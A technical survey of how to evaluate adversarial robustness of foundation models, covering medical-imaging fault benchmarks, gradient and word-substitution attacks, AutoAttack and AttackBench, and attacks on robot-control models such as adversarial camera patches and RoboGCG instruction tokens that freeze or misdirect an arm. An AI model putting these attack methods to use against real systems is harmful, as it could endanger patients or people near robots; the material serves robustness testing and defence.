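All of these tests assume that someone is trying to make the model fail. In medicine, blurred scans and misspelt notes are more common than attackers, and some researchers think evaluators should start with those problems. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was steady performance across several datasets. Only 9.8% had a test on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, of which 16 would have had no test and 2 a test on synthetic data. Xian and colleagues point out that steady performance across datasets is weak evidence, because people usually don't know how the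 datasets differ.

Xian and colleagues contrast two ways to design a test. A threat-based test allows any change within a mathematical distance, such as a certain number of edited characters in a patient's record. A priority-based test uses problems people expect in practice, such as misspellings and confused drug names in a record, or common imaging faults in a brain scan. They object that distance limits don't guarantee natural-looking inputs, and that they cover many cases that would never matter. They propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, a list of priorities that evaluators can turn into a small number of measurable tests.

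Xian and colleagues' example for a pharmacy chatbot includes conversations of up to 12 turns, incomplete patient information, harmful drug combinations, typing errors, questions about drugs that do not exist, and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot must refuse. Their example for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans includes machines from the four largest manufacturers, common imaging faults, and images that are not MRI scans. Such a specification handles label preservation well because someone who knows the task can state the right response to each item, but an attacker will look for whatever the list omits. Xian and colleagues accept that the two approaches overlap and that developers will need to update the list.

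Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, built a benchmark of 40 types of realistic faults in medical images, across eight kinds of imaging. Twelve are general, such as blur, noise and rotation, and 28 imitate the faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants leave on CT scans. To make the faults comparable, they adjust each one until the image reaches a set value of SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. There are five levels of severity, with SSIM between 0.90 and 0.98 at the mildest and between 0.50 and 0.59 at the most severe.

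SSIM measures how similar two images are overall, not whether they show the same medical content. A small tumour could vanish from a scan that still scores above 0.90. Shifting the whole image slightly to one side can lower the score sharply without making the scan harder for a radiologist to read. Images with the same SSIM may therefore differ in how difficult they are for a doctor, and at the severe levels some may no longer contain the answer.

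The benchmark tests two models that outline organs or lesions and five that answer in words. The outlining models are scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover. Nine of the 15 most damaging faults were specific to medical imaging, which suggests that tests with general photographic faults would miss much of the risk. The fine-tuning method also mattered. Under perturbation, models with all their weights retrained lost 0.025 of their overlap score on average, while models fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, lost 0.048. Most of this gap comes from SAM-Med2D. Under the general faults, that model lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full retraining, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. Cui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fine-tuning method is the main factor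 in robustness.

Among the models that answer in words, robustness varied with the task. MedGemma's score for locating objects in images fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, while caption quality hardly changed. On questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best clean accuracy at 67.0% but lost 36.1 points, while MedGemma lost 3.1. Cui and colleagues attribute the large drop in the locating score to fine-tuning, which they used only for that task. The task itself might explain the drop equally well, since small distortions matter more to an exact position than to a general description.

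MedFM-Robust averages its results over faults, as DEEPSEC did over attacks, and does not search for the fault that does the most harm to each image. Suppose a model gets 90% of images right under each of ten faults, so its average is also 90%. If the same 10% of images fail every time, robust accuracy is still 90% when an attacker picks the fault for each image. If each fault defeats a different 10%, that attacker can defeat every image, and robust accuracy is 0%.

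If the faults and their weights match what occurs in a hospital, the average score estimates how well the model will perform there in ordinary use. A worst-case score cannot provide this estimate, because a successful attack shows that a harmful input exists but not how often one would occur by chance.

Which changes to allow and whether to measure average or worst-case performance are separate choices, although most benchmark designers make them together. An evaluator could take the imaging faults from a specification like the one Xian and colleagues propose, limit each to the strength that real scanners produce, and search for the combination that most reduces the model's performance on each scan. This would measure the worst case over changes that occur in practice. A radiologist would still need to check a sample of the altered scans, because several mild faults together can hide a finding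 that would stay visible under any one of them.

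## Choosing the attacks and the effort each one gets

An attack searches among the changes the evaluator allows. Trying all of them is feasible for little more than one or two substitutions in a short DNA sequence, so the score depends on which attacks the evaluator runs and for how long.

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular white-box attack. It starts from the original input, or from a random point within the budget, and takes a series of small steps. Each step moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If the step goes over the budget, the attack moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

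$$x^{(k+1)} = P_{\Delta(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(k)}, y)\Big)$$

where η is the step size, 𝓛 is the loss and P is the projection back into the allowed set Δ(x). With a budget of 8 and a step of 3, a pixel that starts at 100 might move to 103, then 106, and then 108, because 109 is over the budget.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size as one of two common reasons why PGD fails. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

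The other reason is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where the z's are the model's raw scores for the classes, called logits. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every other p is close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by 12 in raw score. The other probabilities are then about 0.000006, which is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but the lead becomes 120 and the other probabilities fall to about 10^−52. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

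One published defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy loss, and to 44.50% with a different loss and five random restarts.

PGD needs inputs that can change by small amounts, which rules out letters of DNA. An evaluator can run it on the model's embeddings, but the altered embeddings usually match no real sequence, as with SafeGenes. An evaluator can also use the gradient to estimate which substitutions would raise the loss most, and then run the model on the most promising ones. This produces real sequences, but the estimates can be poor because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a letter is a large one.

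### Replacing words

Text has the same problem as DNA, and researchers who study language models have developed attacks that replace whole words. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. It begins by deleting each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

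$$I_w = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here F_y is the model's score for the correct class, X is the text and X∖w is the text without the word w. If the deletion changes the predicted class, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's score. TextFooler then works through the words from the most important down, skipping common ones such as "the" and "when":

1. It looks up as many as 50 synonyms in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with a similarity above 0.7.
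2. It discards any that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses another language model to check that the text still means roughly the same.
4. If any candidate changes the prediction, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

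BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidate replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, then takes BERT's most likely words for each position. The attack gives BERT the complete sentence at this second step, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For tasks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, BERT-Attack also needs a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

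Both attacks work well on English text. On film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT model from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using an average of 1,134 queries per review. BERT-Attack cut accuracy to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries.

Most of TextFooler's safeguards have no counterpart in DNA, which has no parts of speech, no common words to skip and no model trained to judge whether two sequences mean the same thing. Without them, TextFooler is just a greedy search for damaging substitutions. BERT-Attack seems easier to adapt because many DNA models are also trained to fill in missing pieces, but the replacements they suggest are those common in similar sequences, which can still change the sequence's function. For example, the mutation that causes sickle-cell disease produces an ordinary valine codon. If a DNA model's tokens vary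 in length, replacing a token of four bases with one of six also inserts two bases, which changes how the cell reads every later codon in a gene.

An evaluator can replace a text attack's synonym list with the table of synonymous codons in protein-coding regions, but non-coding regions have no comparable table. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) knew of only one attack designed for genomics, FIMBA, so in *GenoArmory* they adapted TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PGD to DNA models.

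### Searching by trial and error

The simplest black-box attacks make a random change, send the result to the model and keep the change if the model's score gets worse. Square Attack does this with square patches of colour, without computing or estimating gradients. This kind of attack is easy to adapt to a new domain because it needs only a way to generate allowed changes, although its efficiency depends on generating good ones. Square patches suit photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. In a table, the order of the columns is often arbitrary, so a block of neighbouring columns has no special meaning.

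Trial and error can also take a long time. NIST says typical recent attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000.

### Looking for the smallest change

PGD and Square Attack look for any error within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

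$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Some of these attacks adjust a limit as they run, tightening it whenever they find an error and loosening it when they don't.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change to each input, and the sizes of these changes give the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. The model's robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 4 and 60% at a budget of 8. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each budget. Like any attack, a minimum-norm attack may miss a smaller change, so the sizes it reports are upper bounds on the true minimums.

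For DNA, the natural distance is the number of changed bases. Forecasting is harder because a forecast is never simply right or wrong. The evaluator first has to define an error, such as a forecast at least twice as far from the truth as the original. The distances depend on that definition.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each input

No single attack works best on every model, so evaluators combine several. AutoAttack, the suite behind RobustBench, has four components:

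| Component | Access | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | White-box | Any error within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | White-box | A change to a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | White-box | The smallest change to a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Black-box | Any error within the budget | 5,000 queries |

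APGD is Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check.

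The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) solves the problem of vanishing gradients:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\text{best wrong score} - \text{correct score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 10 gives −20/40, which is also −0.5, so inflating the scores alone cannot hide a model's gradients.

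AutoAttack has no settings to tune because APGD adjusts itself and Croce and Hein fixed everything else in advance for all models and datasets. They did this because evaluators often tuned attacks badly, which made weak defences look strong. When they ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published score, which the model's inventors had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation.

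Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4 and attack B breaks inputs 4 to 7. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, so the average is also 40%. But an attacker who can use both breaks inputs 1 to 7, so the worst-case success rate is 70% and robust accuracy is 30%. To find this, the evaluator runs A on all ten inputs and B on the remaining six, where it breaks 5, 6 and 7. The order affects the amount of computation but not the final score. It also affects how many inputs each attack appears to break. B breaks three inputs here instead of four because A had already broken input 4, so these counts are a poor way to compare attacks.

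Three defences from Croce and Hein's tests show how much the choice of attack matters. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Inventors of the defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues (k-Winners-Take-All) | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
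| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |

An evaluator who used only APGD with cross-entropy would have rated the first defence excellent. FAB broke no images against the second. Against the third, the four attacks together broke more images than the best single attack, because they succeeded on different ones.

AutoAttack does not transfer directly to many specialised tasks. Its DLR loss needs at least three classes, the targeted version needs four, and targeting nine wrong classes requires ten in total. Many DNA tasks, such as predicting whether a sequence is a promoter, have only two. An evaluator could instead use the plain difference between the two class scores, but Croce and Hein found this loss up to 21 points worse than DLR on some image models. The modified attack would also be untested, whereas AutoAttack has been used on dozens of models.

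### Giving every attack the same effort

Researchers who propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they often allow the attacks different amounts of computation. Giving each attack the same number of steps does not solve this, because some run the model several times per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each forward pass, which computes the model's output, and each backward pass, which computes a gradient, as one query. Its software wraps the model in a counter and stops an attack after 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. It then takes the best altered image the attack found, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

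They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. To score an attack, they plot the model's robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve. Stronger attacks give smaller areas. They then combine all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image, and compare each attack with this combined result:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{*}}$$

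Here ρ₀ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image, A_a is the area for the attack being scored, and A_* is the area for the combined attacks. This optimality index is 1 if the attack matches the combined attacks at every budget up to ε₀ and 0 if it breaks no images in that range. The final ranking uses each attack's average index over several models.

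Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then ε₀ is 8, and the area under the curve is the average distance, 5. An attack that finds distances of 2, 4, 8 and 10 has an area of 5.5, because distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. Its index is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5) = 0.83.

One very robust image can give every attack a nearly perfect index. If the smallest known changes are 2, 4, 6 and 80, an attack that finds 2, 4, 8 and 80 scores 0.99. Yet at a budget of 7, that attack would give a robust accuracy of 50%, when the true figure is at most 25%. A high index therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of robust accuracy at a given budget.

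None of the attacks reached an average index of 100%, which supports combining them. The most surprising differences were between versions of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of restarts. ART runs the attack from five random points and the original code from one, so ART's version used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. With more queries, the extra restarts might have helped.

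An attack's original code is not always its best version. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget, APGD's original code, which used cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version, which used DLR loss, scored 97%. Some other programs crashed, for instance when an image had a particular label. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises evaluators to check an implementation before relying on it. A description of a test that used APGD is therefore incomplete unless it names the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

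### Building a suite under a budget

AttackBench gives every attack the same query budget, which is fair for ranking attacks but wasteful for testing a model, because some attacks find nearly everything they will ever find in their first 100 queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues set a total budget and let an algorithm divide it among the attacks.

They start with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including variants that restart from random points or target particular wrong classes. They run the whole pool on 17 training defences and record how each attack's distances shrink as it uses more queries. The smallest distance that any attack finds for each image gives the attack frontier, which is the lowest robustness curve the pool can produce. It plays the same role as the combined attacks in AttackBench.

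The algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it considers adding an attack or giving an existing one more queries, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000 per run. It picks the option with the largest gain in the average optimality index per extra query:

$$g = \frac{\text{new index} - \text{old index}}{\text{extra queries}}$$

For example, suppose the index stands at 90%. Attack X would raise it to 94% with 400 queries, and attack Y would raise it to 92% with 100. Y gains twice as much per query, so the algorithm adds Y first. It then scores X again, because X may break many of the same images as Y and so add less than before. It continues until the budget runs out or no attack raises the index further. Because the algorithm never takes queries away, the suites for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image are nested, and an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. This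 greedy method does not guarantee the best possible suite.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks for one fixed perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues optimise over the whole robustness curve, which covers a range of budgets.

Random restarts take up 8,700 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ∞ suite. Restarts hurt ART's version of APGD because they used up a small budget too early, but here the algorithm adds them only when the benefit justifies the extra queries.

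Scionis and colleagues then tested their suites on 13 defences that they had held out. This table compares the 12,000-query suites with AutoAttack:

| Type of budget | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at least as low at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
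| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new suites did better on average than AutoAttack with ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. AutoAttack was slightly stronger with ℓ∞, the most common type. Across all three types, the new suites matched or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget in 28 of 39 cases.

AutoAttack used fewer queries than the 12,000-query suite because it stops working on an image once it succeeds. It averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out defences, depending on the defence and the type of budget. The larger query budget alone does not explain the ℓ2 result, since even the 4,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences at its usual budget. On several of the weaker defences, though, AutoAttack used only a few hundred queries.

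The index comparison is less certain. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. With ℓ∞ budgets, most of the scores for both methods are above 99%, so a small error could change which one comes out ahead.

The frontier is also limited by its pool, which contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. If none of them could get useful gradients from a model, the suite could score close to 100% on the index and still badly overstate the model's robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites don't reliably test such models. Anyone evaluating Chronos, the forecasting model whose binned inputs block gradients, would need to add black-box attacks to the pool.

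### Signs of a weak attack

An evaluator can't prove that an attack found everything, but some results show that it didn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs, and many researchers now check for them when they propose a defence. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for one image classifier:

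| Warning sign | Accuracy of the classifier under attack |
|---|---|
| An attack with one step beats one with many | 76.31% with 1 step, 43.65% with 20 |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | 59.17% with images made to fool another model, 43.65% with full access |
| An unlimited budget does not reach 100% success | 0%, so every attack succeeded |
| Random changes succeed where the attack failed | No successes in 100 random tries per image |
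| A larger budget does not help | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 |

Each sign would show that the search is missing changes it should find. RobustBench's automatic warning is a version of the black-box check. The classifier passes all five checks, but some are not very demanding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying 100,000 or more random changes, rather than 100. Comparing 1 step with 20 also leaves open whether 40 would do more damage. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises.

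The unlimited-budget check is especially useful because the evaluator knows in advance that a working attack should succeed on every input. In AttackBench, one attack from the Foolbox library succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the size of the change. The attack was at fault, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. The same check works for DNA, because an attacker with unlimited substitutions can turn any sequence into another of the same length that the model puts in a different class. The evaluator also has to lift other restrictions, such as a rule that allows only synonymous codons, or a working attack may fail the check.

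In new domains, white-box and black-box attacks may search different sets of changes, so comparing them also requires care. For example, PGD might change a DNA model's embeddings while a black-box attack replaces letters in the sequence. Either attack could then succeed more often without the other being faulty.

Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is strong. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. The defence still fails against an attack that averages the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise.

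*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a different problem, in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. None of the four defences it tests with this problem shows a clear warning sign. Against one of them, Sense, PGD succeeded 40.14% of the time, more than a one-step attack (27.29%) or either of two black-box attacks (9.90% and 37.90%). An unlimited budget gave 100% success, and random changes never worked. Yet Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to measure Sense's robust accuracy at 34.22%, compared with the 57.23% its inventors had reported.

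*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators of faults in an attack's search, which software can check automatically while the attack runs, and tests them on more than 15 models in three domains. These indicators can show the evaluator what to fix, whereas a poor final score shows only that something went wrong.

### A fixed suite or an open one

A benchmark can run the same attacks on every model or invite anyone to attack the models however they like. A fixed suite makes models easier to compare and prevents anyone from improving a model's score by tuning an attack badly. It is also practical to run on every new entry. In an open contest, dozens of skilled attackers may target a famous model while nobody tries to break an obscure one, which may then rank higher only for that reason. RobustML's shortage of volunteers shows that this risk is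 real.

The same attacks are not equally strong against every model. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers developed those attacks against older defences. Developers can also tune a model to resist the four attacks in a known suite such as AutoAttack without making it more robust. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

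A fixed suite also restricts which models a benchmark can include. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard but prefer reliable scores for fewer models. Such exclusions could do more harm in a specialised domain. A forecasting benchmark with the same rules would have to leave out Chronos, so Chronos users would learn nothing from it about their model's robustness.

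RobustBench runs a fixed suite of attacks on every entry and has a separate column for the best attack anyone has found. This compromise suits new domains even better than photographs. AutoAttack had already lowered the published scores of dozens of image models before RobustBench adopted it. No suite for DNA, time series or robots has a comparable record, so outside attackers are more likely to find something the standard attacks missed. They should have to follow the same limits on what an attack may change and report how many queries they used. The benchmark should also show how many outside attacks each model has faced, so that readers can tell a model that has survived several serious attempts from one that nobody has tried to break.

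## Comparing models built in different ways

Researchers usually develop an attack against one model. If an evaluator runs it on other models and it rarely works, those models may be more robust, or the attack may not suit their internal design. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they all take pixels as input and output a score for each class. Specialised models vary more in their inputs and outputs. Two DNA models may split the same sequence into different tokens, a difficulty GenoArmory also faces, and two robot-control models may use unrelated codes for the same arm movement.

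### Six attacks on three robot-control models

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran published attacks on the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. Each model controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO, a standard collection of tabletop tasks. The benchmark uses four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each: Object, Spatial, Goal and LIBERO-10, which is the hardest. It also covers attacks that tamper with training data, but the six described here change only the images or text given to the trained model.

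Three of the six, UADA, UPA and TMA, come from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. All three put a small coloured patch in the camera's view. UADA pushes each movement towards the extreme furthest from the correct one, UPA turns the arm away from its path, and TMA pushes it towards a movement that the attacker has chosen. RoboGCG adds tokens to the written instruction. PGD and FreezeVLA alter the camera image, and FreezeVLA looks for an image that keeps the arm still whatever the instruction. The table gives average success rates over the four suites:

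| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | The robot fails the task | 100.00% | 39.45% | not applicable |
| UPA | The robot fails the task | 94.15% | 43.55% | not applicable |
| TMA | The robot fails the task | 100.00% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| PGD | The arm stays still throughout | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
| RoboGCG | The arm stays still throughout | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0.00% |
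| FreezeVLA | The arm stays still throughout | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA is the most vulnerable of the three models and π0-fast the most robust. They may be right, but the comparison favours π0-fast. Earlier researchers had tested most of these attacks only on OpenVLA, and the team ran each attack with its released settings, so most of the attacks were tuned to OpenVLA rather than to the other two models.

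### How tokenisers and output formats block an attack

An action tokeniser converts movements into tokens that a language model can produce. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and uses one token per number. Neighbouring bins are about 0.007 apart and stand for almost the same movement, so an attacker gains little by pushing the model into the next bin.

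UADA takes advantage of this ordering. For each number i, it averages the positions of the bins, weighted by the probability that the model gives them, and then tries to bring the average close to the far end of the range:

$$y^i_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{b} p^i_b\, y_b \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{far}}\right)^2$$

Here p is the model's probability for bin b, y_b is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and y_far is the end of the scale further from the correct movement. Suppose the correct value is 0.3, so the far end is 1. If the model is certain of the right bin, the loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If a patch makes the model split its probability equally between the bins at 0.3 and 0.9, the average position becomes 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16, so the attack can use the gradient of the loss to improve the patch.

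π0-fast uses a different tokeniser, which *FAST* (2025) describes. It takes a run of successive movements and converts the path of each number over time into slow and fast frequencies. It rounds the results, then replaces common runs of rounded values with single tokens. *ActionPiece* (2026) contrasts this with simple binning, which represents each number and each time step separately. A FAST token can cover several numbers at once, and token 500 does not mean a bigger movement than token 499. UADA's weighted average is meaningless for such tokens, and UPA also relies on reading positions from bins, so Li, Zhao and colleagues did not run either of them on π0-fast.

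An evaluator could probably adapt UADA. Every step of the tokeniser is easy to reverse, according to *FAST*, so the evaluator could choose a sequence of extreme movements, encode it, and optimise the patch until the model produces those tokens. TMA already works in much the same way. It raises the probability of chosen tokens and does not need them to be in order, so it can run on π0-fast.

RoboGCG, a white-box attack, had a 0.00% success rate against π0-fast on all four suites. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) explains that RoboGCG adjusts the tokens of the instruction step by step to change the model's response. In OpenVLA, seven tokens specify a complete movement, so an attacker who wants the arm to stay still has a short, fixed target. The same seven tokens would mean something else in π0-fast. FreezeVLA kept π0-fast still in 59.80% of trials, so the model can be frozen. RoboGCG most likely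 failed because it does not transfer to π0-fast.

The 0% does not show that a better text attack would succeed either, because some robot models are barely affected by extra words. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) added two random ordinary words to the instructions of eight models. Success rates fell by 69.1 and 36.3 points for two of them but changed by no more than 4.5 points on average for the other six. π0-fast was not among the eight, and its robustness to altered instructions will remain unknown until someone rebuilds RoboGCG for its tokeniser.

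Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the ranking to the tokenisers and suggest that simple bins make a model easier to attack. But SpatialVLA also uses bins, on a grid adapted to the data, and UADA's success rate was 60 percentage points lower on it than on OpenVLA. The three models also differ in other ways, such as how they represent three-dimensional space. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same data, once with each tokeniser, and attack both versions.

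*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of robot model that have no action tokens. Continuous regression models output the numbers for a movement directly, while flow-matching models start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. An attack that raises the probability of a token cannot run on either kind. Flow-matching models can also produce different movements from the same altered image on different runs, so the attacker has to average over the noise.

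Models without action tokens are still vulnerable to attacks suited to them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), placing a textured sphere 3 centimetres wide in simulated scenes lowered the average success rate of two such models, RDT and π0, by between 31.2% and 39.9%.

### Counting ordinary failures as attacks

For UADA, UPA and TMA, AttackVLA defines the attack success rate as one minus the robot's task success rate. But robots also fail when nobody attacks them, and AttackVLA's table has no column for that. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists published success rates without attacks: 76.5% for OpenVLA, 78.1% for SpatialVLA and 85.5% for π0-fast. On those figures, a patch that did nothing would score 23.5%, 21.9% and 14.5%. For π0-fast, the comparison by suite is:

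| LIBERO suite | Published failure rate without an attack | Failure rate under TMA |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Spatial | 3.6% | 26.0% |
| Goal | 11.4% | 15.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Average | 14.5% | 24.75% |

TMA appears to add about ten points on average, but only three on LIBERO-10, where its success rate looks highest.

Figures taken from another team's work are only a rough guide, because that team's copy of a model may perform differently. AttackVLA provides closer evidence in its other experiments, which include tests on normal inputs of copies of the three models trained on partly tampered data. The π0-fast copies failed 22.3% to 24.5% of the time in these tests, almost as often as the ordinary model did under TMA. The SpatialVLA copies failed 39.0% to 42.9% of the time, a range that includes UADA's success rate of 39.45%. The tampering may have made these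 copies worse than the ordinary models, so TMA's real effect on π0-fast could be anything from almost nothing to about ten percentage points.

Copies of OpenVLA can differ widely in how often they succeed. OpenVLA completed 51.6% of 500 LIBERO-10 runs in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), close to the 53.7% in *Beyond Which*. AttackVLA's tampered copies completed between 76.6% and 89.2%. A single team's estimate is also uncertain. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measured OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite at 83.5% over 200 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.7% to 88.0%.

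The same problem affects AttackVLA's test on a real robot arm. π0-fast failed 42.5% of the time with a printed TMA patch in the scene, while a tampered copy, working normally on the same arm, failed 40% of the time. Over 200 trials, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary failures make it hard to know what an attack caused, and call for more refined evaluation. One simple improvement is to run each episode twice from the same starting position, once with the attack and once without, and count the episodes that the robot completes only without the attack.

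The other measure, whether the arm stays still, is less affected by this because a working robot rarely stands still for a whole episode. But it misses other kinds of damage. If PGD makes the arm swing wildly and knock over a cup, the attack still counts as a failure. PGD's 17% on OpenVLA therefore can't be compared with UADA's 100%.

### Attacking the backbone or the finished system

Most users fine-tune a foundation model before they use it, so an evaluator has to decide whether to rank the pretrained models, often called backbones, or the systems developers build from them. Testing a backbone takes fewer resources because the attack needs no labels or particular task. The attacker looks for an altered input whose embedding, the list of numbers the backbone produces for it, is as far as possible from the original input's embedding. A task-level attack instead follows the gradient through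 the whole system to change its final answer.

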